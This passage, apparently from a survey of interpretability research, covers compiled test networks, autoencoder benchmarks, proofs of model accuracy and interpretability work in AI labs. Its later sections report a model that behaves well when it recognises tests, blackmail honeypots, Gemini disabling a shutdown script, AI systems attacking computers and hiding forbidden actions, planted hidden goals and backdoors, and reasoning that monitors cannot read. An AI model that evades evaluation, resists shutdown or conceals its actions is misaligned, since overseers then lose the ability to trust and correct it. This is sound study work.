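When an explanation fails this test, the model may still contain the information, but its trained layers have not been shown to add to what a random network preserves. A wrong explanation can also pass. For example, "y = x1 − x2" is wrong for the distance network whenever x2 is larger, but it would probably pass if x1 were usually the larger number.

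*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its test a low bar because several incompatible explanations can all beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of such explanations for a tiny XOR network, and testing against more random networks would not help anyone choose between them.

### Networks compiled from a program

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Instructions that act on one token at a time become MLP layers, and instructions that combine information from several tokens become attention heads. The compiler places each instruction in a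 layer after the instructions it depends on, and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the text "xacx", the steps are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP layer calculates the second row, and an attention head averages it to get the third. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 represent the input and the other two each hold one of the calculated rows. An explanation that put the averaging in the MLP would be clearly wrong. Miller and colleagues found, using compiled networks, that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation.

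Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Most are zero, each variable has its own dimensions, and the networks omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use. The weights are regular enough that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train another network to recover the program from them. This second network recovered the exact program in more than 30% of cases and an equivalent one in more than 70%. Similar success is unlikely on an ordinary language model.

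Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unneeded information and stored less important variables in superposition.

*InterpBench* (2024) goes further by training 85 small transformers to follow the circuits of compiled programs, so that swapping activations in a transformer has the same effect as swapping the matching values in its program. An 86th network follows a simplified version of the name-choosing circuit from GPT-2 small. The trained weights look more natural than compiled ones, but people still chose the algorithms. A method could do well on all 86 networks and still fail on a network that learned its own algorithm for a messier task.

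### Known features and known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues, who tested the partly random autoencoders, also generated artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set each autoencoder to find the right number of features. When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about two-thirds of the variance.

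When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so that score did not show which had found the right features. The test may be unusually hard because it allows only five dimensions for each active feature, though it is also unusually easy because its features occur independently.

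In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test that uses real language. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activations with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Each active neuron's contribution to the layer's output is also known exactly, so an autoencoder or transcoder should be able to recover those contributions.

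Transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation, did better than autoencoders, which only copy its output. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output direction and the closest direction found was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. A list of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something about the true directions, but its matches were still far from exact.

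The transcoder had an advantage because the layer it imitated was built like a transcoder. When Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina changed the sparsity rules so that the two no longer matched exactly, the transcoder still scored at least 1.5 times as high. This makes the ranking more convincing for sparse layers, but does not show that it holds for the dense layers of most language models.

They also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons typically combined about 150 of the original neurons, including some with unrelated functions. This supports the idea that compression makes neurons mix features. Cammarata's shrunken image layer stayed interpretable, perhaps because it could learn broader categories, whereas this layer had to copy an existing set of narrow ones.

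### Ranking methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five language models. In the part of the benchmark about finding circuits, the best methods either used gradients to estimate how much each model component matters or trained switches that turn components on and off.

The other part compares methods for finding where a model represents a chosen variable. Distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to train a direction for it, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the original neurons. The comparison is somewhat uneven because autoencoders are trained without a target variable. Still, on this evidence, someone who already knows which variable they want has little reason to start with an autoencoder.

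Other researchers then competed on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, for circuits, it helped to combine several methods and to filter out parts whose effects were unstable. Each entry's score was the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards small circuits that behave like the whole model. This score can be used to rank methods on models whose true circuits nobody knows, but it has the same weaknesses as any other faithfulness score.

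For variables, methods that used nonlinear rules to translate activations improved results substantially. Models may store some variables nonlinearly, or the rules themselves may contribute to the results, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Running each winning method on an untrained copy of the same model would show how much the rules contribute.

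## Proofs that bound what an explanation leaves out

Control tests can show whether a method tends to find the right explanation, but not how much a particular explanation omits. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring this by turning the explanation into a proof that the model is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. Where the explanation doesn't specify what part of the model does, the proof assumes the behavior that would reduce accuracy most, so gaps in the explanation lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

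Suppose the inputs to the distance network are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and an explanation establishes only that the output is x1 − x2 whenever x1 is at least as large as x2. A proof based on this explanation has to count all other pairs as errors, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 50.5% (5,050 of the 10,000 pairs), although the network is always right. Explaining the remaining pairs raises the guarantee to 100%.

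What Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation gives the unexplained parts of a network the most harmful values they could take, whereas mean ablation may happen to do little harm.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. People write the argument, which shows that, for any weights, the calculation never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. A computer then does the calculation for one particular network, and the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A mistaken explanation can lower this minimum but can't make the guarantee false. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes the most operations. An explanation is useful if it leads to a high guaranteed accuracy with far fewer operations.

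### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million (64⁴) possible lists.

The researchers read the algorithm from one network's weights and then checked that it also described the others. The head attends more to larger numbers. Its raw attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, and the network exponentiates these scores to convert them into shares of attention, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to, raising each number's output score roughly in proportion to its share of attention.

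On the list 7, 20, 19, 3, for example, 20 gets about 77% of the attention and 19 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 20. Lists that repeat the second-largest number are harder. On 19, 19, 19, 20, the three 19s together get 47% of the attention and 20 gets 53%, so the network is right by a narrow margin. If adding 1 to a number multiplied its attention by less than 3, this algorithm would get the list wrong.

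The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one list in 7,000.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 types of proof on each network. The table compares three, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks.

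| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the model's decomposition | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The decomposition separates where the head attends, what it copies, and a direct path by which the last number affects the output without passing through the head. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type must be right on a list if it is right on a set of simpler lists. The simpler lists keep the original's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value from it. For 3, 7, 20, 5, they include 3, 3, 20, 5 and 7, 7, 20, 5. The computer therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four. The proof also assumes that the numbers appear in the least favorable order. Checking every list takes about four million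 times as many operations as this proof, and gives a guarantee less than five percentage points higher.

The shortest of the three proofs does not check every combination of three numbers. Because attention depends mainly on size, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. It also assumes that the direct path does as much harm as it could for any last number. These worst cases often cannot occur together, so the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%. The networks are right on 99.92% of lists, so nearly all of the missing 30 points come from the proof rather than from errors by the networks.

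The guarantee also depends on how skilfully people write the proof, so a weak guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is poor. Suppose two parts of a network add 5 and 1 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 1 and 5 on another. The lead is 6 both times, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately would guarantee a lead of only 2. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the predictable variation in one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the shortest proof uses the same explanation and about the same number of operations but guarantees only 34.9%.

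### Approximation and compounding errors

Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true. Checking every list leaves 2³⁰ numbers, one for each possible answer to each list. The decomposition reduces this to about 2¹⁴, and the shortest proof in the table to about 2¹³.

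Shorter proofs thus tended to use more understanding of the model, partly because of how the researchers designed them. Their failure to shorten one step is more informative. They knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do so, and they could not find a way to check the copying that took less computation than multiplying out the full matrices.

More faithful simplifications also lose less accuracy. Some proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with a rank-one version, in which attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This is a good approximation because the table's main component is about 620 times as large as the next, though the ratio varies between networks. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks with a larger ratio. In the type with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the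 variation in the guarantee.

Approximating several parts at once is much harder. The attention table is a product of smaller matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

For example, if 100 quantities are each off by 1 in an unknown direction, their sum could be off by 100, but if the directions are as random as coin flips, it will typically be off by only about 10. To use the smaller figure in a proof, someone has to show that the errors tend to cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they do. This is a serious obstacle for large models, since it had already made some of the proofs about a one-layer network fail. In 2025, Ayonrinde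 and Jaburi called informative guarantees for much larger models a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but wrote that nobody knew how to obtain them.

### Proofs about addition and permutations

The four-number networks have no MLP, usually the hardest part of a transformer to simplify. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add modulo 59 with the Pizza method, in which an MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running every input.

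Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's 512 neurons work like the schoolbook method of finding the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum would be

∫ relu(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ is the neuron's angle, which runs over a full circle, and w is again the size of one step. The result is largest when c is the right answer.

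A finite number of rectangles misses the curve slightly. Yip and colleagues separated out a part they could handle exactly and showed that the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. The positions and widths of the rectangles then limit the error for every input at once. In the network they studied most closely, the proof limited the error to between 48% and 70% of the average size of the correct value, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The limit is loose because the proof adds up the sizes of the rectangles' errors, although many of the errors cancel. The researchers could see the cancellation but did not know how to calculate it efficiently.

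They also found that the network's scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variance explained, against 86%). The Pizza explanation had missed a weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where Pizza is weakest. The two methods are therefore less distinct in trained networks than the formulas suggest.

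In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to examine the dispute described earlier, in which two research groups gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of network. The network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. One group thought the network multiplied matrices representing the rearrangements. The other thought its neurons sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets and used these to rule out wrong answers.

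Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both groups had overlooked and wrote a program to test their new explanation. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, a single run is enough to check this idealised network on every input. The program also calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by more than this difference in the idealised network, the real network must also give the right answer.

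They ran the program on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the new explanation. All 100 networks fit the patterns that the two earlier groups had observed, so checking for those patterns alone would not have revealed the differences.

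A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against the coset explanation, because they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically. Interventions on the network's activations had the opposite weakness, because they gave similar results even on a network that the coset explanation could not describe. A short proof with a high guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero may mean only that nobody has found a better proof.

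### Substitutes under small rewordings

None of the proofs above covers a language model, but in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from the language models they stand in for. They tested whether these readable substitutes stay accurate, and whether the same features stay active, when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.

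They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a chosen target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. For each type of rewording, they recorded the range of every activation at the target word and treated these ranges as the sides of a box. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from the original sentence's top 20. The table gives the overlap between these two lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 20 with ten features in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

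| Model and substitute | One word replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

A better search might find even less overlap. But the box also contains combinations of activations that may not correspond to any sentence, so ordinary rewordings could reduce the overlap by less than these figures. One of Ladner and Althoff's examples replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a request about how to culture a sample. Four features related to biology disappeared from the top eight at a point the search found in the box, but Ladner and Althoff do not report that the reworded sentence itself produced that result.

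To measure faithfulness, they calculated a number δ such that no value in the substitute's output differs from the model's own value by more than δ anywhere in the box. The calculation follows the whole box through the substitute and the model's layer at once. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and the proof gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the substitutes are less faithful there. If only the upper bound had risen, the cause might have been a looser proof.

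Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to reduce its error over whole boxes as well as at individual points, which cut the proven limit by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from about 74 to 14, though the autoencoder copied the original sentences slightly less accurately. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box.

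Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its most likely next word for 21% of the rewordings that replaced a single word. A faithful substitute should change when the model does, so low overlap alone is not evidence of a bad substitute. Comparing the substitute with the model's own values, as δ does, is a fairer test of faithfulness.

Each guarantee covers a single layer. The guarantees could be linked into one for the whole model only if each layer's box contained everything the previous layer could produce. The box for GPT-2's sixth layer was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also note that even a faithful substitute may lack a feature for the behavior an auditor is looking for.

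### Estimating averages instead of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since concentrated on such estimates. It wants to calculate a network's average behavior from its weights more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power.

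The distance network's average output is easy to calculate without running the network. If x1 and x2 are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their difference follows a bell curve with variance 2. Each hidden unit then averages √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.564, so the average output is 1.128. Estimating this average by running the network on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.09.

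Deeper networks are harder because relu changes the shape of the distribution and later layers combine values that are not independent. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tracked a limited set of statistics, called cumulants, from layer to layer. The simplest are averages, variances and covariances. Higher-order ones measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of them generally makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

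In random networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, this method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. For networks with polynomial activation functions, it is also provably faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width when the estimate must be sufficiently precise. The method's advantage grew as the event in question became rarer, which matters most to someone looking for dangerous behavior that almost never appears in tests.

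The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why structure helps with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability separately with a few million runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A worst-case proof would have to allow for that possibility unless someone could rule it out.

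ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations behind such estimates. An explanation could be as long and as hard to understand as the network itself, because an algorithm would process it. If this works, ARC could estimate how often a model behaves dangerously even if no one could say how the model works.

The published results so far cover networks with random weights, which have no structure from training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate. ARC hopes to record the structure as training creates it, partly because someone could in theory scramble a finished network's weights so that no feasible analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs.

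## Evidence from practical use in AI laboratories

The estimates that ARC hopes for do not yet exist for the models that companies release, so the companies' researchers have had to find out how they can use partial knowledge of a model's internals.

AI laboratories test an interpretability method on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare it with simpler methods. If the method outperforms them, it is useful for that task. The explanation behind it could still be wrong or leave out model behavior that the task did not involve.

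### Detecting harmful requests

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. These are usually scored on how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations with few active features, and the team could not tell how much practical difference a better score made. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested whether the features help to detect users who intend harm, and reported the results in 2025. Some of these users add a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

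The researchers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set of 4,046 prompts mixed harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

Each classifier's score is how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new kinds.

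The autoencoder did worse on the new prompts, although Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better because a classifier limited to a few readable features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

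They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. Using the copy instead of the original lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. The copy had lost information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the loss. Friedman and colleagues had found the same pattern in much smaller models.

The successful probe explains very little. It finds a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model uses it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the direction may capture a mixture of many concepts. Not knowing this did no harm in the experiment, but it would matter more if someone invented a jailbreak unlike those tested, because nobody could tell from the probe alone whether it would still detect harmful prompts.

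The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. While looking for features that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the researchers found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, which helped the linear probes too. The final scores therefore understate what the readable features contributed.

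Simpler methods can also find such flaws. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without autoencoders, for example by reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

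Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the wrong ones. They did not treat one task as decisive, and cited an experiment on detecting misuse of biology in which autoencoders had a slight advantage. But other researchers had reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering them, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

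In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though better than keyword searches.

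### Searching for a hidden goal

The other kind of use, where the researchers do not know what they are looking for, is harder to score. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic solved this by training a hidden goal into a model and asking researchers who had not been told the goal to find it, as Smith, Nanda and others describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The exercise resembles the control tests with compiled networks, except that the known answer is a goal instead of an algorithm. Sparse autoencoders helped find the goal, but so did semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning and doesn't require access to a model's activations. The exercise is therefore good evidence that autoencoders can help an audit, but weaker evidence that they are necessary.

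The searchers did not need to know how the network stored the goal or turned it into behavior. Those details would matter to anyone who wanted to remove the goal, since the experiments on editing facts showed that finding something and changing it are different problems.

The exercise is also easier than a real audit because the searchers know there is something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known answer to check the findings against and cannot know when to stop looking. Even in the exercise, identifying the planted goal would not prove that the model had no others.

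Shone and Dunlap audited altered models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the unaltered model. This helped an auditor find several kinds of planted behavior, including backdoors, which are responses that only a particular trigger sets off. The comparison narrows the search considerably, but it requires a copy of the earlier model and would probably miss any behavior that model already had.

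### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behavior and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Smith, Nanda and their colleagues, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. The 0% score therefore did not show whether the model would also behave well outside tests.

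Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* says that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. They were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

To weaken the model's recognition of tests, the researchers used a very simple method. They recorded the activations on a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and on another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one from the other:

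v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the tests. For example, if the two prompts give activations of (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction is (4, 0), and subtracting it from an activation of (6, 3) leaves (2, 3). References to being tested became much less frequent in the model's output. The model also misbehaved more in some scenarios, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one.

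Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on longer simulated conversations and on honeypots (scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior).

The researchers knew of a direction that influenced how the model talked about tests, but not how the model recognises a test or how recognising one changes what it does. A direction from a single pair of prompts also includes every other difference between them, such as their wording.

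These gaps mattered little for deciding whether to trust the score of 0%, provided that the misbehavior was not a side effect of disturbing the network. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues call such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Control directions like those in Eftekharizadeh's experiments would help to detect them.

The gaps matter much more for the 8% figure. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate in real use could be higher. It could also be lower if the disturbance itself caused some of the misbehavior.

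Other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the tests without mentioning them, or it may have believed the situation was real and behaved well. The outputs are the same in both cases. If researchers chose whichever direction produced the most blackmail, they would be selecting for misbehavior. They have to choose the direction by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, before anyone looks at the blackmail rate.

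The problem persists. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behavior.

### Methods judged by results

Partly because of these cases, Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a "proxy task" on today's models that tracks the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that an objective test can confirm.

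Smith, Nanda and their colleagues give several reasons for the change. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what they do. Building models to be readable, as with weight-sparse models, seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for the most capable systems. The team wants to judge full reverse-engineering by its results on tasks as well, but does not claim that it is useless.

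The team conducted one of its own investigations without using the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment, where it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

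This is good evidence that clearer instructions fix the problem in that setting. It also makes self-preservation a less likely explanation, since a model with a strong tendency to avoid shutdown should have resisted the clearer instruction too. But the test could not rule out a weaker tendency that a firm instruction overrides.

The team acknowledges that people can optimise for a proxy task and lose sight of the goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score but still miss strategic deception.

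*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure tends to crowd out judging it by what it teaches people about a model. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, yet it has to compete with methods that ignore them. The projects that survive this competition may not be the ones that taught people the most. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may be useful for monitoring although nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which statement.

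The Sonnet 4.5 study partly fits this criticism, because it changed an important number but left the way the model recognises tests largely unexplained. But dropping tasks does not guarantee understanding either, since Nanda's team had spent months improving the scores of autoencoders and felt it had learned little. The team also argues that a proxy task can measure understanding directly if researchers have to find a hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behavior.

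A commenter on the essay by Smith and Nanda objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have produced one. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The work by Lindsey's team on Sonnet 4.5 offers some support for the first view, since it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks valuable for checking a final result, but not particularly helpful for reaching it. Nanda's team regards Lindsey's as unusually successful at this kind of exploration, and points out that it has early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

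### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the study of weight-sparse models, still defends the more ambitious goal of full understanding. He expects it to work like a debugger, which lets programmers inspect every step of a program. Programmers can also look for a fault by printing a few values as the program runs, but this gives them only a little information at a time and can mislead them. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when several explanations fit a model's behavior equally well. For example, a model that is scheming against its developers may behave exactly like one that is not.

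Gao also expects future systems to be very different from current ones. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but someone who understands why a method works has a better chance of noticing in time.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports the first part of this argument. Both explanations of the good behavior predicted a score of 0%, and an intervention on the model's internals gave researchers a reason to prefer one of them. Shone and Dunlap provide another example. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The researchers didn't understand the whole network in either case, so these examples show that studying a model's internals is useful,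 but not that the understanding has to be complete.

One reply to Gao is that complete understanding is unattainable, because being certain of the answer to even one question about a model would require establishing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. If the aim is only a better-supported answer, the ambitious programme starts to resemble the pragmatic one. This is a fair objection to the word "full", but the two programmes still lead to different experiments. Gao wants researchers to adopt stricter tests of faithfulness and gradually raise their methods' scores, although every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far. He hopes this will lead first to a readable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then to larger ones. Nanda's team would rather work on the most capable models from the start.

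Cammarata is more optimistic than either. He wants researchers to study a network's own neurons without first training a substitute, and to have AI agents run many experiments on those neurons. This would avoid a substitute's errors but leave unexplained how the neurons work together.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had also changed its research priorities. The team had been the best-known advocate of understanding networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

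One reason is that the company increasingly needs such research in its current safety work to explain misaligned behavior, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.

Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the case for always starting with the simplest method. Nanda's team could explain the shutdown incident by reading what Gemini had written, but this would fail on a model that did the relevant thinking without writing it down.

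Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate after something has gone wrong. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Whether such an act was a mistake or something worse can depend on what the model represented internally at the time.

These arguments are about urgency and do not imply that full understanding is impossible. They do show that the two laboratories' teams, which had invested heavily in full understanding, no longer expect it soon enough to rely on it. The new uses are still demanding. An investigator who tells the public why a model attacked a company is making a claim about the cause, so the explanation must be correct as well as useful. Someone who monitors a model for unspoken intentions needs to know how often the monitor misses them.

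Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one tool for this kind of work, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words for the concepts they represent. The lens averages Jacobians, which are tables of how much a slight change in each earlier value affects each later value, over many positions in a large amount of text. The newer version sorts the activations into groups, calculates a table for each, and combines the tables in a way that mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

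The result is still one fixed linear formula for each layer, so opposite effects can cancel out, as they did in LIME's formula for the distance network around (4, 4). Researchers can test a concept that the lens reveals by intervening on the model. If the lens reveals nothing suspicious, they have much less evidence to determine whether a suspicious concept was absent or the lens averaged it out.
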